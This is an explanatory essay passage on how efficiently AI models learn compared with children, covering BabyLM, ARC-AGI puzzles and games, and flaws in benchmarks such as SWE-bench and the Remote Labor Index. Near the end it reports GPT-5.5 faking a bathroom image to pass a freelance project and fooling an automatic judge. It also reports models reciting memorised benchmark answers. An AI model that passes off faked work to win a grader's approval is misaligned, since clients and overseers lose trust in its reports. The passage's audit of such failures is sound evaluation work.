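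The researchers trained models on conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and other simple texts. For the 10-million-word results in the table, they first removed the sentences that showed the rules directly. The models then chose between correct and incorrect sentences. The children's figures come from older studies.

| Rule | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
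|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself" | 53% | 73% | 58% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |
| "Can the man who is tall swim?" | 56% | 52% | 38% (age 3 to 4½) | 80% (age 4½ to 6) |
| "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and similar limits on questions | 68% | 82% | 55–67% (age 3 to 4) | 78–93% (age 4 to 5) |

The children acted out sentences or produced their own, so 50% is the guessing rate only for the models. Small differences between the columns are therefore not meaningful, but the gap for "herself" is larger. Estimates of what children have heard by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million words, so by six and a half they probably do better than the model after hearing less language than it was trained on. On yes-or-no questions, ten times as much text didn't help the model. It did much better on a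 fourth rule, about when "want to" can become "wanna", scoring 92% with 100 million words.

These results weaken Chomsky's argument, because the models did better than chance on all four rules after only 10 million words, without direct examples or built-in grammar. The results also show that the models used their input less efficiently than children do.

### Evolution's contribution

One reply is that children inherit the results of evolution, so the factor of 77,000 leaves out most of the human training data. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that living things have carried out between $10^{50}$ and $10^{52}$ chemical operations since life began. They describe this history as the training of natural intelligence and compare it with the $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ bits of data used to train a language model.

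Chemical operations aren't examples, though, and a child inherits very little of that history. Evolution may have needed an immense search to find a good genome, but the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, each one of four. It can therefore hold at most 6 billion bits, which would fit on a DVD. Even the lower figure for the model's data is more than 10,000 times as large.

A small inheritance could still save a lot of experience if it contains the right assumptions, such as Chollet's examples of objects that persist and agents that have goals. If missing assumptions of this kind are what hold models back, building some in should help. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

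- They trained a model on strings of nested brackets before it saw any English, to prepare it for clauses inside clauses.
- They steered the model's attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence.
- They made the model favour recent words at first and gradually relaxed this, in imitation of a child's growing memory.

The second and third methods improved scores on general grammar tests, but none of the three consistently improved scores on the rules in the table. This may be because each method was a poor imitation of what children have.

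Whether to count evolution as part of human learning depends on the question. A comparison of which learning method is better should count it, along with the decades of engineering behind machines. But a test of whether a person or a machine will do better at a new job after 20 examples should let both start with whatever they already have. The claim that machines will outperform people is about results, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and in it people benefit from what they inherited through evolution.

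### Sight, touch and conversation

Children also see, touch and talk to people. But Yang, Bisazza and colleagues point out that blind children learn to speak too, so sight can't be necessary for learning grammar from the amount of language a child hears.

Training on images hasn't improved machines' grammar much either. In BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers build the best model they can from about as many words as a child encounters. The 2025 contest had separate tracks for models that learned from images as well as text and for models that learned by interacting with a larger model. Charpentier and the other organisers report that scores were generally higher in the main text track than in either of these. They suspect that the design of the image track was part of the reason. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that models trained with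 images did worse on tests that involve only language.

Sight and touch probably matter more for physical knowledge than for grammar, and physical knowledge is where models trained on about as many words as a child hears do worst. Captioned pictures are also a poor substitute for dropping a cup and seeing what happens. The lack of a child's sensory experience may well explain why these models do so badly on physical knowledge, but it is a less convincing explanation for their results on grammar.

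Conversation has given a more promising result. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a small model on 90 million words, then had it write stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. After a million words of this interaction, its stories scored higher than those of a model trained on 500 million words without feedback, so the interaction did as much for its stories as 410 million more words of training text.

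The million words don't include the small model's own practice, which came to 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each. The larger model that trained it also scored its progress, so the small model may partly have learned to produce what that particular model scores highly. Scores on most other language tests hardly changed, and feedback did almost nothing for a model trained on only 20 million words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) gives less reason for hope about conversation, and according to its full title, reinforcement learning inspired by child development isn't enough either.

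### More subjects, fewer connections

Language models are trained on text about law, chemistry, medieval history and many other subjects, in dozens of languages, which is far broader than what a 13-year-old has heard or read. If Hinton is right that a chatbot holds thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, this breadth accounts for much of the gap in how much text each needs. For example, a model that gained 5,000 times as much knowledge from 77,000 times as much text would need only about 15 times as much text for the same amount of knowledge. Hinton's figure is an unmeasured impression, so the true ratio could be much larger or smaller. Breadth doesn't explain the results of experiments with child-sized training sets, where models trained on mostly simple English still learned less from it than children do.

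Hinton's other point, that models manage with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, is about storage, which is different from learning quickly. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections and 100 million words has a million connections for every word. A model with $10^{12}$ weights and 7.7 trillion words has nearly eight words for every weight. People have plenty of room and few examples, while models have to fit an enormous amount of text into a small space, so it isn't surprising that models store it compactly. (Many of the brain's connections also serve sight and movement.)

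### Whether the gap is closing

Models trained on little text have come surprisingly close in grammar to ordinary models trained on far more. Saldaña Ulloa tested Pythia-160m, an openly available model trained on about $2.3 \times 10^{11}$ words, on a set of sentence pairs called BLiMP. It chose the grammatical sentence 74% of the time. In 2026, one of the leading entries in the stricter of the BabyLM competition's English tracks scored 73%. That track allowed only 10 million words of training text, about 23,000 times less than Pythia's, though a model could be trained on the same text about ten times. The comparison is rough, because Pythia may have reached its score well before the end of training and the two tests may have differed in detail. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) also notes that BabyLM's standard tracks don't limit computing power, so entrants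 can use more computation on each word.

World knowledge has improved much less. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the public standings in the same track on 8 September 2026. The team's own entry led with an overall score of 42.25, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. According to the team, an AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the winning method on its own, so machines may help to close the gap. The overall score is hard to interpret because it averages nine measures with different scales, but some of the individual measures are clearer. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten entries compared in the paper scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would score 37.5. On questions about where an object was after several moves, they scored between 17 and 29.

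Wilcox et al. (2025) similarly conclude from the first BabyLM contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Progress is hard to measure from year to year because the organisers keep changing the tests and rules. For 2026, they also merged the image and interaction tracks into the main English ones.

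The largest models have improved, though they don't learn from fewer examples than before. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine parts of the grammar test by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues. Machines need thousands of times more English text than a child does, but there is enough of it for them to learn to judge English sentences well.

### Where examples are cheap and where they are scarce

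Machines' need for more examples than people matters least when they can produce their own. AlphaZero could play far more games of chess in a few hours than a person could in a lifetime, so it hardly mattered how little it learned from each one. The same applies to programming and mathematics problems that a computer can generate and check.

Machines can also learn from text that other machines write. The main archive of recorded speech to children has only about 29 million words of English, so Feng and colleagues also used up to 200 million words of dialogue that GPT-4 wrote. Models improved more on tests of word meaning and world knowledge when trained on these dialogues than when trained on the archive's transcripts. GPT-4 had read far more than any child, and its dialogues let other models learn some of what it knew from much less data.

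Simulated data can't supply knowledge that no model contains yet. A hospital may have seen only 40 patients with a rare disease, and a simulated patient is useful only if someone already knows how the disease behaves. Lloyd and Reilly expect the shortage of data to become a bigger problem for robots and driverless cars, which have to deal with the physical world.

Collecting data from many places can make up for inefficient learning. Suppose a mechanic needs to see 200 faulty heat pumps to become competent and a machine needs to see 20,000. At a firm that repairs ten a week, the mechanic would be ready in 20 weeks and the machine in 38 years. A manufacturer that gathered records from a thousand such firms would have the 20,000 examples in two weeks.

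## How well machines handle tasks they have not met before

Pooled records only help with faults that have already been recorded. If a manufacturer releases a newly designed heat pump, the mechanic and the machine both have to diagnose its faults from a few cases and what they already know. Adaptability is the ability to do well at an unfamiliar kind of task after little practice. It is hard to test because developers can train a model on any task they have seen, which makes the task familiar. The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to get around this problem. They grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs them.

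### Puzzles with a hidden rule

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) typically shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that floating blocks fall to the bottom of the grid, or that everything except the largest shape is removed. It changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its third version.

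Machines were slow to improve at these puzzles. In 2020, the winner of a competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%. Scores rose quickly after developers built models that reason at length before answering. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version of the puzzles and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

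The puzzles were probably somewhat familiar to the models by then. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. Those are the codes in ARC's data files, but neither ARC nor the codes were mentioned in the prompt. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

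Even a very small network can do well on ARC puzzles if it trains only on ARC data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million weights. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles in the first version of ARC but only 17% in the second.

### Games without instructions

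ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game called cd82, one key turns a container and another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

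The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space and simple physics. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and meant for testing companies' models, and 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

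Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the machine takes $a_l$, the machine's score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1 for machines that need fewer actions than the person. (The report's text puts the cap at 1.15, while its formula works out at 1.32.) An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the machine finished. The overall score is the average over all games.

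Here is an invented game with six levels, each of which takes a person 20 actions:

| Level (and weight) | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 80 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the machine scores $3.67/21 \approx 17.5\%$, although it finished two thirds of the levels. The percentage therefore should not be read as the share of games finished. A model that finished every game but took about 3.6 times as many actions as a person would score 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, mistakenly takes a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solves fewer than one game in ten.

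This rule counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour between moves without penalty. Speed therefore gives no direct advantage. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize said it hoped the test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

### What "solved by humans" means

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

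The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was stricter at launch, when it was the second-best of the ten players. Both versions favour people, because games that were too hard for people were excluded from the test and players who got stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline. But the players were beginners, so a machine that scores 100% has matched the typical successful beginner. It is unknown how it would compare with someone who plays puzzle games every week.

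### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores with ARC Prize's Standard harness and with a harness that uses the model provider's own memory features. The Standard scores for the last three models come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
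| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with the provider's features, given its lower Standard score.)

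GPT-6 Astra's two results come from playing the same 55 semi-private games in two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. If it works out on move 10 that a key opens a door and doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on move 11. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record of the game gets long, this harness also replaces older parts with a summary (compaction).

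TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from keeping a good record of the game.

But TNW's headline is overstated, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and the model still has to discover the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features in July, and that Sol reached only 38.3%. That figure is probably for the easier public games, because OpenAI says the features tripled Sol's score, which had been 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. A good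 memory was therefore not enough for Sol, and when neither model had one, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol. The model itself adapted to the games, while the harness determined how much of what it learned it could keep.

The human players also kept their memories between moves, though they had no notepad. In that respect the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, while the Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

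Other harnesses give the model part of a method, worked out by people, for learning the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99% this way on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). However, Zeng and colleagues reran any game with a score below 80 using the stronger Fable 5 and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the score.

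A harness can also be too specific to work on other games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game.

### How OpenAI and ARC Prize read the result

OpenAI attributes the result to the model itself. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI was puzzled that Sol could settle an open problem in mathematics but still do so badly at simple games. It argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9% score and claims that the model has reached the test's ceiling.

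Chollet accepts the use of memory features that any customer can switch on, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost, but he rejects harnesses built for the test. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and admits it was wrong. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. However, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike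 much of the real world.

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. A person who completed a game cost ARC Prize about $18. If outperforming people requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, people were still ahead here.

### Learning in context and learning in the weights

All the Standard and adapter results come from learning in context, in which the model uses the record of its earlier moves while its weights stay fixed. If the record shows that the left key has turned the container three times, the model can predict that it will do so again. This learning is fast, since one observation can be enough, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless the harness saves notes.

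The alternative is to change the weights, as many successful competition entries do through test-time training, in which the system trains briefly on each puzzle before answering it. The system can turn three example pairs into hundreds by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, then run gradient descent on them. This method produced the 53.5% in 2024 and helped a fairly small model win the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The changes can last, but a system loses them if it resets its weights before each puzzle.

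Neither result involves learning over weeks, which is how people get good at a job. ARC Prize designed each game so that a person could solve it within about 20 minutes. METR found that newcomers to a project took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, which gives an idea of how much longer experience helps. Most released models start every conversation without such experience.

Developers can try to make up for this with more context. A context of a million tokens would hold more than a month of the language a child hears and reads, at 21,000 words a day. But a model that writes 100 tokens a second would fill it with its own output in under three hours. Compaction makes room by discarding details, but nobody knows in advance which ones will matter in three weeks.

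Another method stores records outside the model for it to search. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for best paper in the 2026 competition with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, which the model searches by writing code. An agent could use such a history to look up how it fixed a similar fault in March. But looking up a past fix is not the same as getting better at the job. A mechanic who has repaired 200 heat pumps recognises a failing compressor by its sound, and would find it hard to write down how.

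Training a released model on its own experience could in principle produce that kind of skill. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since the late 1980s. The same weights serve many skills, so changes that help with a new task can damage old ones. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small extra set for each customer. Both methods take work, and the company also has to check that a model which keeps changing is still safe and doesn't reveal one customer's secrets to another. Companies usually collect experience from many users instead and train the next version on it. Their models improve over months this way, but that doesn't help an agent that has to learn a particular firm's habits within days.

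### Did the models adapt, or did their developers?

Critics of these tests argue that each new one is unfamiliar only until developers have seen it. Opus 5 was the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

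Some smaller models do well on earlier versions of ARC-AGI but poorly on the next. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the older puzzles measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, the model should have done much better on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Purpose-built systems can also do well without being general. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

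The reply is that the gains have come too quickly, and on too many tests, to be explained by preparation alone. It took about five years for any system to solve half of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within sixteen months of its release, and the leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, even without the adapter. Developers could study only the 25 public games, and the private games follow different rules. A model that works out an unfamiliar game has solved a new problem, even if it first practised on a thousand invented games. People prepare for unfamiliar problems in much the same way, and a mechanic who trained on other machines still gets credit for repairing a new one.

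Both sides are partly right, because a skill can apply broadly within one kind of task and still be weak outside it. Astra can evidently discover the rules of small, unfamiliar games that give quick feedback. Its score doesn't show how it would cope with an unfamiliar job where the goal is vague and the consequences of a mistake appear after a month. The speed of the gains lends some support to the weaker reading of the outperformance claim, that for each task some machine will do it better than people. If developers can master a new format within six months of seeing it, few tasks of that kind will stay out of reach, but this is much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has anticipated.

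A new test is most informative on the day it is released, before anyone has trained models for it. The software used to run the model also affects the score. The scores below 1% in March came from a setup that discarded most of a model's reasoning after every move. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. A high score on the first day, with the memory features switched on, would be better evidence of general adaptability than 100% on ARC-AGI-3 eight months after its release.

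## What a benchmark score shows about general ability

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is direct evidence only about small games with fixed rules. Getting from a benchmark score to the claim that machines will outperform people at every task takes several inferences, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in a benchmark about repairing faulty software. Someone might reason as follows:

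| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It can solve about 80% of these problems | The marking is right, and the model hadn't already seen the answers | Audits of the problems, and tests on unpublished ones |
| So it repairs software better than people do | The problems are typical repairs, and the comparison with people is fair | Construct validity and a good human baseline |
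| So it could do a programmer's work | The model can also handle the parts of the job that the test leaves out | Trials on complete jobs |
| So it will outperform people at every task | The model also has the abilities that programming doesn't need | Tests of those abilities, or evidence that all abilities rise together |

If the first inference fails, the score is no longer good evidence that the model is an excellent programmer, though the model may still be one.

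### Faulty marking and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code and passes if hidden tests then succeed. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

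Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

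In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of making the repair. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the instructions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. For example, the tests for one repair cover all three faults it fixed, but the instructions describe only one.

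A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, so 80.9% was already close to the practical maximum. But contamination helped some models, meaning they had seen a test's problems or answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled that a later version of the software had added an option, which the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of it. Google's model recited details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID.

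Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so a single score can contain both errors. Suppose 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests, and a model solves 400 problems, or 80%, but passes 31 of the faulty ones only because it remembers the answers. It has then solved 369 of the 418 fair problems, or 88%. The 80% score understates its skill on fair problems, unless it remembered the answers to many of those too.

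OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while experienced engineers found 249 broken (34.1%).

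If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of an 80.3% score must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. By their count, at least 14 points of the top score came from broken tasks, so lax tests can't explain all of those points. Models presumably guessed or remembered some of the requirements missing from the instructions.

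Neither audit covered a whole benchmark. The first included only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but likely to miss ones that are too lax. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust.

### Whether a test measures the ability it is named after

A test can have a correct answer key and still measure the wrong thing. Someone who can't swim could get full marks in a written exam about swimming. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and the written exam has little of it as a test of swimming.

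*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability it is meant to measure, the task and the scoring rule. The mathematics benchmark GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer school word problems, and an answer scores only if it exactly matches the correct one. A model that reasons well could still fail because it misreads a problem. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but they think its link to logical reasoning in general needs more support.

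A benchmark's choice of problems can also make its scores misleading. If the problems come from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with by hand. A high score then doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers, which language models make more mistakes with.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

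| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The lack of statistics matters because small differences in score are often due to chance. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so another model that gets 83 may be no better.

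The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Some of its categories also required judgement, and two reviewers classifying the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A more direct check is whether tests of the same ability rank models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to detect social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled those on reasoning tests more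 than those on other bias tests.

How a benchmark is marked can matter as much as what it tests. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. Benchmarks that used a language model to mark free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. Part of a high score may therefore reflect skill at writing the kind of answer that an automatic marker scores highly.

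### What a fair human baseline requires

A benchmark also needs scores from people before it can show that a machine has outperformed them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should disclose how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, the resources people could use and any differences from the model's test.

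The number of people tested matters because individuals vary. Suppose three experts average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average expert is then 70 plus or minus 37 points, so a model that scores 80% hasn't clearly outperformed the average expert. With thirty experts and the same spread, the interval shrinks to about 6 points either way, and the model's lead is convincing. It also matters who is tested, because chemistry students' scores don't show how well working chemists would do.

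Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. A specialist may turn down a low fee, and someone on a flat fee has little reason to work hard on the last questions. ARC Prize addressed the second problem by paying players $5 for each game they completed.

The time limit can determine whether people or machines score higher. In METR's RE-Bench, agents scored higher than experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had more time. Tools can also decide the outcome, for example if a model can run programs while people have to do the same calculations on paper. Comparing a model's best result from ten attempts with the average score of people who had one attempt each also gives the model an unfair advantage.

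Developers don't always give readers enough information to check this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the three. This finding covers the chemistry and biology tests as a whole, not just the human baselines.

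### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two newer benchmarks come closer to real work by comparing a model's product with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote using a price list and international health standards. Other experts compare the model's work with a human expert's and choose the better or declare a tie.

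The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI models on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed. Each project includes the original instructions, input files and finished work. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Three judges decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

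*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two designs. The table adds newer Remote Labor Index results from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety).

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Usual product | documents, spreadsheets, emails | designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
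| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| Highest score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

GDPval scores count ties as successes. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with experts, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it scored 74%. Two equally good experts with the same share of ties would each win 43% and score 57%. The judges therefore preferred the model's work to the experts' by a clear margin on these tasks.

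The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index. 新智元's Chinese news article *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because American export controls had interrupted the test. The 16.1% matches 35 successes in 218 projects, and the later figure of 15.8% matches 38 in 240, so the testers probably finished the remaining 22 projects and Fable 5 passed three of them.

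The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. This is evidence against one of Brand and Burnham's explanations for the gap between the benchmarks, that the freelance projects are long. A model can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. The finding also makes it harder to extend METR's time horizons to freelance work in general, because they are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines.

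The kind of product probably explains more. A model can check a report by rereading it, but to check an animation it has to watch the result and notice errors such as a house changing shape between two shots. Mazeika and colleagues found that early agents often could not check such work. About 46% of their products were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted or unusable files. The agents did best at writing, collecting data, and some audio and image work, which suggests that they would have scored higher on projects more like GDPval's.

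The judges also answer different questions. A GDPval judge can prefer the model's document to the person's even if neither is good enough to send, whereas a Remote Labor Index judge decides whether a client would accept the work. A model could score below 100% on either test and still match people, because a second freelancer wouldn't satisfy every client either.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newest ones get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises their work. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. The median project had cost $200 when a freelancer did it, so a success by Fable 5 would often be cheaper, but not hugely so.

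Replacing the human judges with an automatic one would have made the models look much better. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automatic judge until it agreed with people about older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The automatic judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and anyone who opened its 3D model could see that the two didn't match. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them with one another but not for comparing them with people.

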